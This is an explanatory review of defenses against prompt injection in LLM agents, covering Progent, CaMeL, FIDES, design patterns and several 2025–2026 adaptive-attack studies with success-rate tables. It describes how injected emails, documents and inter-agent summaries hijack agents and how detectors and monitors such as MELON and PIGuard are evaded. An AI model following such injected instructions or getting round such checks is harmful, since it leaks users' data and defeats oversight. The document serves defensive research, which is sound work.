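CaMeL and FIDES both require developers to change how their agents work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a system that sits between an existing agent and its tools. Researchers from UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and the National University of Singapore released it in April 2025.

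Progent has a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages, but only to `alice`. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message and can carry on with the user's task.

A language model writes the rules, because people can't write a new set by hand for every request. In the team's example, the user asks the agent to do whatever a certain to-do email says. The rule-writing model begins by allowing only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes new rules that let the agent read email, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent finds the name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. The agent then reads an email containing an injection that tells it to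 forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The injection might also trick the rule-writing model into proposing a rule that allows the email. Progent therefore gives each proposal to an *SMT solver*, a program that can check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows and *P*′ is the proposed policy. If so, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect immediately. If the new policy would allow any extra call, a person has to approve it. In the AgentDojo experiments, only 6% of updates needed approval.

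On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark with attacks planted in an agent's environment, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both.

The solver contributed little to these low rates. Shi and colleagues wanted to simulate a careless user, so they had Progent approve every proposal automatically. The rates therefore depended mainly on the language model's judgment about what each task required, which is a probabilistic defense. That judgment was good even before the agent had read anything, since the initial rules, with no updates allowed, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%.

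Progent guarantees only that an agent can't gain new permissions without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's security depends on the rules being correct and complete, and that injected text may loosen them during an update. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, and attacks that only change what the agent writes.

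Bob's document would be difficult for Progent, which checks the recipient's address but doesn't track where it came from, as Narisetty and colleagues observe. After the agent read the altered notes, the rule-writing model could propose allowing an email to the attacker's address. The solver would detect the new permission, but the approver would still have to notice that the address wasn't Bob's.

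Progent's main advantage is that people can add it to agents they already have. Developers using LangChain or OpenAI's Agents SDK need only a few changes to their code. Users of OpenHands, a finished agent product, can route its connections through Progent without changing the agent. Attacks succeeded around 1% of the time in all three. Progent also works alongside trained defenses. It reduced the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign from 4.8% to 0.3%.

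### Six patterns for less ambitious agents

In June 2025, people from several of these projects published a guide for developers, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). They doubted that a general-purpose agent built on current language models could offer reliable guarantees, and asked what useful agents developers could build safely if the agents didn't have to handle arbitrary tasks. Their basic rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

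The guide has 14 authors, from Invariant Labs, IBM, ETH Zurich, EPFL, Google, Microsoft, the telecom company Swisscom and the French laboratory Kyutai, among others. Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr had worked on CaMeL, and Andrew Paverd on FIDES. The guide describes six patterns:

- **Action-selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot might send a link to the customer's last order.
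- **Plan-then-execute.** The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can corrupt the message but can't add another tool call.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can get itself misclassified but can't affect how the system handles the others.
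- **Dual LLM.** This is Willison's pattern, and the guide credits him for it.
- **Code-then-execute.** The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL.
- **Context-minimization.** The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply. A customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount can then influence the database search but not the wording of the quote.

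Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these patterns to ten imaginary products. In their email assistant, plan-then-execute fixes the sequence of actions, but an injection in an attacker's email can still affect the contents of the user's reply. With a dual-LLM design, the quarantined model drafts the reply and may include private data it has seen. The user could review each message before sending it, but even a careful reader might miss data the attacker had hidden in the text.

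Willison (2025) welcomed the paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* and the limits it placed on agents. However, he questioned its suggestion that coding assistants use a quarantined model to convert untrusted documentation into a strict format, with function names limited to 30 characters. He suspected that a creative attacker could fit something harmful within that limit. FIDES, which ranks answers by how much information they can hold, raises the same practical question of how much to allow.

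### University work from 2024 and ideas from the 1970s

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Washington had built a system along these lines before CaMeL. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, March 2024) was designed for assistants that run apps from outside developers. When the apps' descriptions and data all go into one model's input, a malicious ride-hailing app could include instructions to inflate a rival's fares. IsolateGPT gives each app its own isolated model. A trusted central hub passes requests between the apps in a fixed format, and the user has to give permission.

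Web browsers and phones had long isolated apps in similar ways. IsolateGPT performed the same functions as an ordinary system on all of the team's benchmarks, and added less than 30% to the running time of about three-quarters of the queries. But an email app's model still reads email and has email tools, so isolating apps from each other would presumably protect less against an injection that misuses only the email app.

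*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, September 2024), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, came closer to CaMeL. The system it describes separates a planning model, which sees only trusted information, from a rule-based executor that can also handle untrusted information. A security monitor tracks labels on the data and keeps untrusted results away from the planner. For instance, if the user appends an outside medical file to an internal one, the combined file is labeled untrusted.

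The three researchers proved, within their formal model, that an attacker can't influence the plan, and their system stopped every attack they tested. They acknowledged that an attacker might still influence the data the plan handles. CaMeL's policies address that gap, but the Wisconsin system had combined a protected planner with information-flow control six months earlier.

Narisetty and colleagues trace these designs back to computer security research from the 1970s. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, Anderson described a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Nobody should be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it should be small enough to verify. The policy checks in CaMeL, FIDES and Progent do this job for tool calls. Progent also blocks anything its rules don't mention, which follows another old principle, *fail-safe defaults*.

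FIDES's labels are based on equally old ideas. In Denning's 1976 mathematical model of information flow, data carries a security class, and the classes determine where it may go. In one version of Biba's 1977 model of trust, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and may no longer change anything above it. FIDES applies much the same rule when it stops an agent from sending an email after it has read one from a stranger.

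CaMeL uses "capability" in a somewhat different sense from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defined it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. CaMeL attaches capabilities to data, and they don't grant access until the system has checked them against a policy. The 1975 paper also defined *confinement*, in which the system lets a borrowed program work with data but prevents it from releasing the data. That definition more closely matches the job of the quarantined model.

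The side channels were also known by 1977, when Denning and Denning were studying how information leaks through a program's decisions, as the salary does in the earlier example.

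## Adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses, October 2025 and after

CaMeL and FIDES are designed for a model that sometimes follows injected instructions. Most other defenses available in 2025 relied on the model, or on a detector in front of it, to make the right decision every time. Their developers had tested them mostly with static attacks.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, adapted their attacks to each of eight defenses and succeeded more than half the time against every one. The defenses included delimiters, a warning in the prompt, Protect AI's detector, extra training on failed attacks, a filter for text that reads like gibberish, and *prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after the outside text.

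The team, mostly from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, used two small agents. Without a defense, the one based on Llama 3 had followed only 9% of the original attacks. Adaptive attacks hijacked it in most cases, whichever defense it had. Protect AI's detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

Zhan and colleagues had full access to the internals of both the agents and the detectors. A company running a closed model could reasonably object that no outsider has such access. They used 100 test cases, tried one defense at a time and did not measure utility. Their attacks were better at causing a single harmful action than at both finding private data and sending it out.

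### Fourteen authors and four kinds of attack

That answer became harder to give in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, in most cases without using the model's internals. The 14 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Northeastern University, ETH Zurich, the startup AI Sequrity Company, and HackAPrompt, which runs prompt-hacking contests. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major academic security conference.

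They chose defenses of four types:

- prompting: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, and RPO, which uses an automatically tuned prompt to block jailbreaks
- training: StruQ, Meta SecAlign, and Circuit Breakers, which is aimed at jailbreaks
- filtering: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor, and PIGuard, a classifier from a team that included Li and Liu
- secret knowledge: Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret phrase after reading the outside text, and MELON, which runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls

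Ten of the twelve defenses deal with prompt injection. For each defense, the team picked whichever attack seemed most likely to work. One automated method used the model's internal calculations, another trained an attacking model by trial and error, and a third had a language model keep rewriting its most promising attempts. The team relied mainly on the last two because it found the first unreliable. It also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

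The automated attackers got a lot of help. When the search program attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. The trained attacker received the section of each defense's paper that explained the method. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacks ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. In their view, a defense that fails after a group of processors has attacked it for a day isn't secure in the cryptographic sense.

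Contestants had less information. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

### What happened to the twelve

The team ran its search program on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each. A scenario counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate of AgentDojo's static attack, then that of the adaptive search. The last column gives utility without an attack.

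| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% | 72% |
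| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% | 58% |

Meta SecAlign's result is in the top row because it is a trained defense. Its makers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search reached a 96% success rate. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching gave almost no protection on three of the four models.

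PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but it cut Gemini's utility from 74% to 39%. Li and Liu had set out to reduce false alarms, so this result is disappointing. Protect AI's detector reduced utility just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

MELON's design assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the second run. On Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about the defense, and in 95% when it had full information about MELON's paper and code. Secrecy gave MELON only a little protection, and it would be hard to keep the design of a published defense secret.

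The GPT-5 Mini column shows how a static test can make a defense look better than it is. AgentDojo's static attack never worked on this model, even with no defense, so any defense added to it would show a 0% attack success rate. The GPT-5 Mini results also fit worst with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness, because spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They ran the search only once per scenario and report that results vary a lot between runs, so the apparent benefit of spotlighting may be partly luck.

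The other four defenses faced different tests. The attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the one requested. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

### People did better than the program

Contestants and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 20. The contestants had an advantage because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program got a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29, and one of them beat the program, with a success rate of 75%.

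Most submissions failed. Contestants attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded with 0.4% of submissions when MELON was in place, down from 11.1% without the defense. Spotlighting seemed to make Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable, with the success rate rising from 28.8% to 43.7%. Each comparison comes from a single scenario, so neither is strong evidence about the defense in general. But an attacker may need only one success in practice, and contestants produced 69 against MELON and 265 against spotlighting.

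### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank defenses. They generally kept the benchmark from each defense's original paper, so what counted as a successful attack varied between tests. Even the rows in the table above aren't strictly comparable, because the search got different feedback from different defenses.

The feedback available to the attacker is a better reason for caution about these results than the attacker's large budget. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't watch it reason or see how confident its filter was. The budget matters less because the search typically needed only 14 attempts to succeed against Gemini with spotlighting and 46 against Gemini with PIGuard.

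The paper calls detectors "useful—but limited", for much the same reasons that Meta gives for using Prompt Guard. But the attacks still worked when the team combined several guardrails.

Rivalry doesn't explain the results very well either. Google researchers helped break Google's Model Armor. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks, had co-written StruQ. Sander Schulhoff, who helped organize the contest, wrote the guide to prompt sandwiching that the paper cites.

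CaMeL and similar designs were not among the twelve. Five of the 14 authors had helped build CaMeL: Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov, Andreas Terzis and Florian Tramèr. They and their co-authors explain that outside text can't change CaMeL's plan, so the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Including it would have given some of the authors an easy success with their own design. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility, and they recommend testing these designs on tasks where the plan has to depend on outside data. The results therefore don't show whether architectural defenses work.

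### Why a failed attack proves so little

The argument for adaptive testing comes from earlier research on image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and for years researchers published defenses that others soon broke with variants of known attacks. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

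Cryptographers avoid this cycle by proving that a system resists every attacker with a given amount of computing power. Nobody can yet do that for a language model's behavior, so Nasr and colleagues argue that passing a test shows only that the testers failed to break the defense. A good test therefore needs capable people who try hard. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time attacking their own defenses and to release them in a form that others can easily attack.

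"The Attacker Moves Second" also draws a lesson for training from image classifiers, which became meaningfully more robust only when the attacks kept improving during training, not when the collection of attacks was fixed. StruQ and Meta SecAlign both used fixed recipes for generating attacks. OpenAI's 2026 hierarchy training is closer to what worked for images, because its attacks kept improving.

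### AutoDojo and a less privileged attacker

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, objected that the October 2025 tests were hard to rerun on new defenses, partly because they relied on human experts. Their benchmark instead generates new attacks for each system it tests. A language model can revise the attack up to six times. It isn't told which defense is in place and receives only the number of times each attempt succeeded. The final text has to work across several different user requests.

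They tried ten defenses on five models. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

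The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28.0%, the clearest and most extreme case of a static test missing a weakness. On the other four models, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard between 0.8% and 10.5% of the time.

In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required the program to submit a newly written attack, even when an existing one worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

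Results also depended heavily on how much the user's request left open. PIGuard let through 17.3% of the adaptive attacks when the request named the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text said, such as completing a to-do list. The second figure comes from only 24 test cases, but the explanation is convincing. If the agent is supposed to take its tasks from a document, an attack can look like ordinary content, and a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect.

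Attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on each of the five models. Its utility was poor, though. On GPT-4o-mini it completed 26.3% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for the undefended agent. Progent kept much more utility but let a few attacks through. The AutoDojo team had a stake in two of the ten defenses it compared. Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao had worked on PIGuard, and several members had built ROPE, one of the strongest performers.

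### The same defense at 12% and 96%

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defenses before proposing their own, RETA, which closely resembles PIPETTE. They recorded the success rates of the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each defense, then averaged each type across defenses. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points.

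All six adaptive attacks together had an average success rate of 12.5% against Qwen3-4B trained with Meta SecAlign's method. Nasr and colleagues had reported a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign. Both figures can be right because the tests differed in several ways.

The most important difference is probably what counted as a success. The October 2025 search had up to 800 attempts at each scenario and needed only one to work. AutoDojo's figures measure how often one finished attack worked across many cases, and the 12.5% averages weak attacks with strong ones. The October 2025 numbers are a better guide to whether a determined attacker will eventually succeed, while AutoDojo's are a better guide to what happens when a stranger with little feedback plants one piece of text and waits.

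Attack success also depends heavily on the target model. With no defense in place, AutoDojo's attack succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that a single search method succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and about 5% on GPT-5. Attacks developed on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5. But when the testers allowed four independent attempts at each GPT-5 task, at least one worked on 30% of the tasks.

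Extra feedback did not help the attacking program that Ma and colleagues tested against PIGuard. When it could see the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote attacks that the agent then ignored. Doubling the number of revisions to twelve raised the rate slightly, to 30.8%.

He and colleagues ran static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks, which take more resources, on only 40, and they picked those 40 because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Part of the gap they measured, between 21.7% and 41.8%, may therefore come from the choice of cases. Even so, the gap was largest for PIGuard, the defense with the best static results. Its average rose from 3.3% under static attacks to 33.8% under adaptive ones, while spotlighting stayed just below 30% under both.

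### Stronger attackers in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the best models had become much harder to fool with older attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The only adaptive attack program that outsiders could download and rerun also did badly, even against the previous generation of models.

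The Google DeepMind team therefore asked whether the leading models had solved the problem, and concluded that they hadn't. It built an attacker from AI agents that work in parallel and share notes on what they have tried, and tested it in 100 invented scenarios against several open models and four versions of Gemini with Google's external protections switched off. The attacks succeeded even against models that had looked robust in the public contest. Among the open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash were remarkably easy to attack.

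The attacker's goals in this test were mostly harmless. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attack has to make the agent also record health readings. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model may refuse an obviously malicious action while still following instructions from the wrong source. The test is therefore good for measuring whether models follow instructions only from the right source, but its success rates don't measure how often an attacker could steal data or money.

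Every target became easier to attack when the team gave the attacker a more capable model. A defense's score therefore goes out of date as attackers get better models, even if the defense doesn't change. Few teams release their adaptive attack programs, because criminals could use them too, so a defense's designers can't easily keep repeating the test.

Some designers still publish only static results. *RAISED*, an October 2026 paper on a new trained defense, limits its claims to attacks fixed in advance. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack program, which made no progress against most of the systems they tested. They didn't count this in their defense's favor because, they wrote, the program's failure was "not evidence of adaptive robustness".

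## Tests in 2026 of defenses that enforce rules outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their October 2025 attacks, so at the start of 2026 the excellent reputation of these designs rested mainly on static tests by the teams that built them. Other groups have since tested several of them. Their reputation for security has held up so far, but the attacks were much weaker than the ones that broke twelve other defenses. The designs often reduced utility far more than the original papers had suggested.

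Some claims about these systems follow from their design. A stranger's email can't add a step to CaMeL's program, because the program is already complete when the email is opened. Confirming this requires checking CaMeL's code but not running a benchmark. Other claims rest only on measurements, such as Progent's 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which may change with a better attacker or a different model writing the rules.

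### Progent with a small open model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used the same model to write the rules, whereas Progent's designers had used GPT-4o. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every attacker goal in its setting, and ran the whole test three times. They also wrote one adaptive attack by hand, designed to make the rule-writing model allow the attacker's action.

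| Setting | Attack success, no defense | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defense | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The utility figures come from runs under the static attack. The office results can't show whether Progent improves security, because no attack worked there even without it. In a typical case, the small model answered the user's question and ignored the injected text. Progent still cut the agent's utility in half in that setting. In the other two settings, Progent reduced the average success rate of the static attack from about 39% to about 6%.

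The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the static one, but this is weaker evidence for Progent than it sounds. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording they aimed at the rule-writing model also made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They admit that they tested one defense, on one weak model, with one attack template. They ran no automated search for better attacks and didn't try an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow. The three runs gave very similar results, but they used the same tasks and attacks, so this shows only that the result is repeatable.

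All four authors work for LaunchSafe, a vendor building products on the same kind of defense, so they had a commercial reason to want Progent to resist the attacks. They disclose this and call their result "one small-scale data point", but it agrees with other evidence. Progent's designers reported that their own adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, and AutoDojo's automatically revised attacks didn't raise the success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini either.

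The loss of utility is harder to reconcile with earlier results. Shi and colleagues had reported almost none, and in AutoDojo, Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility by only 3.5 percentage points. Here it lowered utility by 18 points, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The most likely explanation is that a small model writes poor rules, which block steps the user needs. If so, a company can't save money by having a cheap model write the rules.

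### Rules that people write

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, took the language model out of the rule-writing. They wrote four sets of checks themselves, each stricter than the last, for 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools that change industrial settings. They then ran 156 static attacks against each defense on each of two small models. These are the shares in which the attacker's goal was achieved:

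| Defense | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on each call's arguments | 10% | 21% |
| More careful checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the current task | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest checks, the two models still tried to carry out the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs. The checks stopped nearly all of these attempts.

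Every attack that got past the strictest checks was on the same task, in which the agent may write a report on a pressure reading and the attack makes the report false. On the larger model, that attack worked every time, which accounts for the whole 7.7%, or one task in thirteen. This failure follows from the design, because a rule can specify which report the agent may write but can't determine whether the report is true.

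The larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks both with the strictest checks and with no defense. The researchers had written the rules for tasks they had designed themselves, so the apparent large advantage over Progent may not hold in a company, where employees will ask for things that nobody has listed.

Deterministic checks can also contain mistakes. The team separately ran its checks on 33 attacks, many of which disguised the arguments of a tool call. The simple argument checks would have allowed 18 of them, the more careful ones 6, and the strictest 1. The simple and careful checks had looked equally good in the main test because its attacks didn't use these disguises.

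Developers can also apply fixed rules to what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine configurations, one of which blocks any reply that contains a piece of the system prompt. By design, this filter stops the model from quoting the blocked text word for word, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. But it can't stop a paraphrase, and it works only for secrets that the developer can list in advance, which rules out protecting every private sentence in an email assistant user's inbox.

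### What CaMeL's policies add, and what they cost

CaMeL adds policies as a second protection alongside the fixed program. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the effect of the policies by running CaMeL with and without them. They used AgentDojo's banking setting, which has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, and repeated each combination three times. Many of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the attack counts cover only those that did.

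| Model | Policies | Successful attacks | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

The policies stopped the few attacks that had worked, but they also kept CaMeL from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The CaMeL team had reported a loss of only seven percentage points, with a different model and across all of AgentDojo. The new test had just 16 tasks, so the exact size of the loss is very uncertain, but it was large on both models.

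Few attacks succeeded even without policies, largely because the fixed program rules most of them out. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a step that the user's request would never produce. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program has no payment step for an attacker to exploit.

In the other 47 combinations, the program contains the kind of step that the attacker needs. For example, when the user wants to pay a bill, an attacker might change the account number. Without policies, CaMeL's safety then depends on whether the attack works on the quarantined model. The attacks rarely worked on these two models, but they were static, and a better attacker could succeed more often. The policies guarantee protection against the attacks they cover.

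The fixed program should have prevented two of the five successful attacks. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction required. The program stayed fixed, but the file's instructions determined what the agent did.

Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss of utility for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable policies. Of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, it completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", so some of the lost utility comes from requests that are unsafe to carry out automatically. A real product could ask the user to approve some of these requests instead.

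Garby and colleagues also built an agent called Randori, whose privileged model can make exceptions by marking particular data as acceptable for a particular step. It does this while writing the program, before it sees any real outside data. Randori completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

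This is a much better balance than CaMeL achieved with its policies turned on. However, Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and its designers tested it only on banking. When they disallowed exceptions, Randori blocked every attack, but its utility fell from 75% to 62.5% on one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% on another.

### Requests that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo is an easy test for a defense that sets the agent's plan at the start. If the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the agent can plan to read the file and send the money before it opens the file. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. The outside text in AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions, so a defense loses little by ignoring every instruction in that text.

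They wrote 60 harder tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one outside instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. On average, a task takes 7.1 steps and has 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

CaMeL's utility fell sharply because the agent has to follow its original program, which can branch only for possibilities the privileged model anticipated. Progent's utility also fell sharply, because having more tools available made it harder to write accurate rules about which ones the agent needed. Ma and colleagues later ran CaMeL on the same tasks as part of AutoDojo. On every model, CaMeL stopped all the attacks but completed none of the tasks.

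A score of zero is less surprising given that AgentDyn's designers deliberately chose tasks that don't suit a fixed plan. About 6% of AgentDojo's tasks require replanning and all of AgentDyn's do, so neither benchmark is a good guide to how often a company's own requests will require it. The two CaMeL results aren't fully independent, because three people worked on both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues concluded that none of the defenses in the AgentDyn comparison did well enough for real use. Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and Prompt Guard 2 let through too many attacks. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard reduced utility almost to zero because they couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Defenses that aren't architectural can therefore also reduce utility, and most of them can't guarantee security in return.

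### CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs

CaMeLoT, published in September 2026 by Nikolaou and colleagues, looks for policy violations in CaMeL's program before the first step runs. It converts the program into a map of every state the program could reach, then gives the map to a *model checker*, software that tests whether a rule holds along every possible path.

In the example of Bob's document, one rule might be:

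`AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)`

`AG` means "always, on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the program sends an email. Bob's address came from the quarantined model, so CaMeLoT counts it as untrusted and the program breaks the rule. The model checker returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model can then rewrite the program.

Rules of this kind can also cover the whole job. For example, a security team could require that every incident ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed on. CaMeL's ordinary policies can't easily express this because they apply to one tool call at a time.

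Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. They left out the injections, so the experiment doesn't measure attack success. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT 51, with 42 tasks completed by both. CaMeLoT is meant to run in front of CaMeL, so a program would have to satisfy both. The researchers had mostly switched off rewriting for this test, and without it the combination would presumably have completed about 42 tasks. CaMeLoT can avoid wasted work on a bad program, but this experiment gives no reason to think it recovers the utility that CaMeL loses.

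The new checks reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in full. Most of the rest depend on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT also treats uncertain data as untrusted, so it sometimes blocks safe programs.

In a separate test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs the researchers had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This difference was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express.

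### Multi-CaMeL protects agents that use other agents

In some products, one agent now divides a job among several others. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such a system can be vulnerable even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this paper and the original CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The coordinator gets the applications from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarize them, and puts the summary into a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model reads the whole request, including any attack that survives in the summary. The messaging agent then writes a program that sends the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to Julie.

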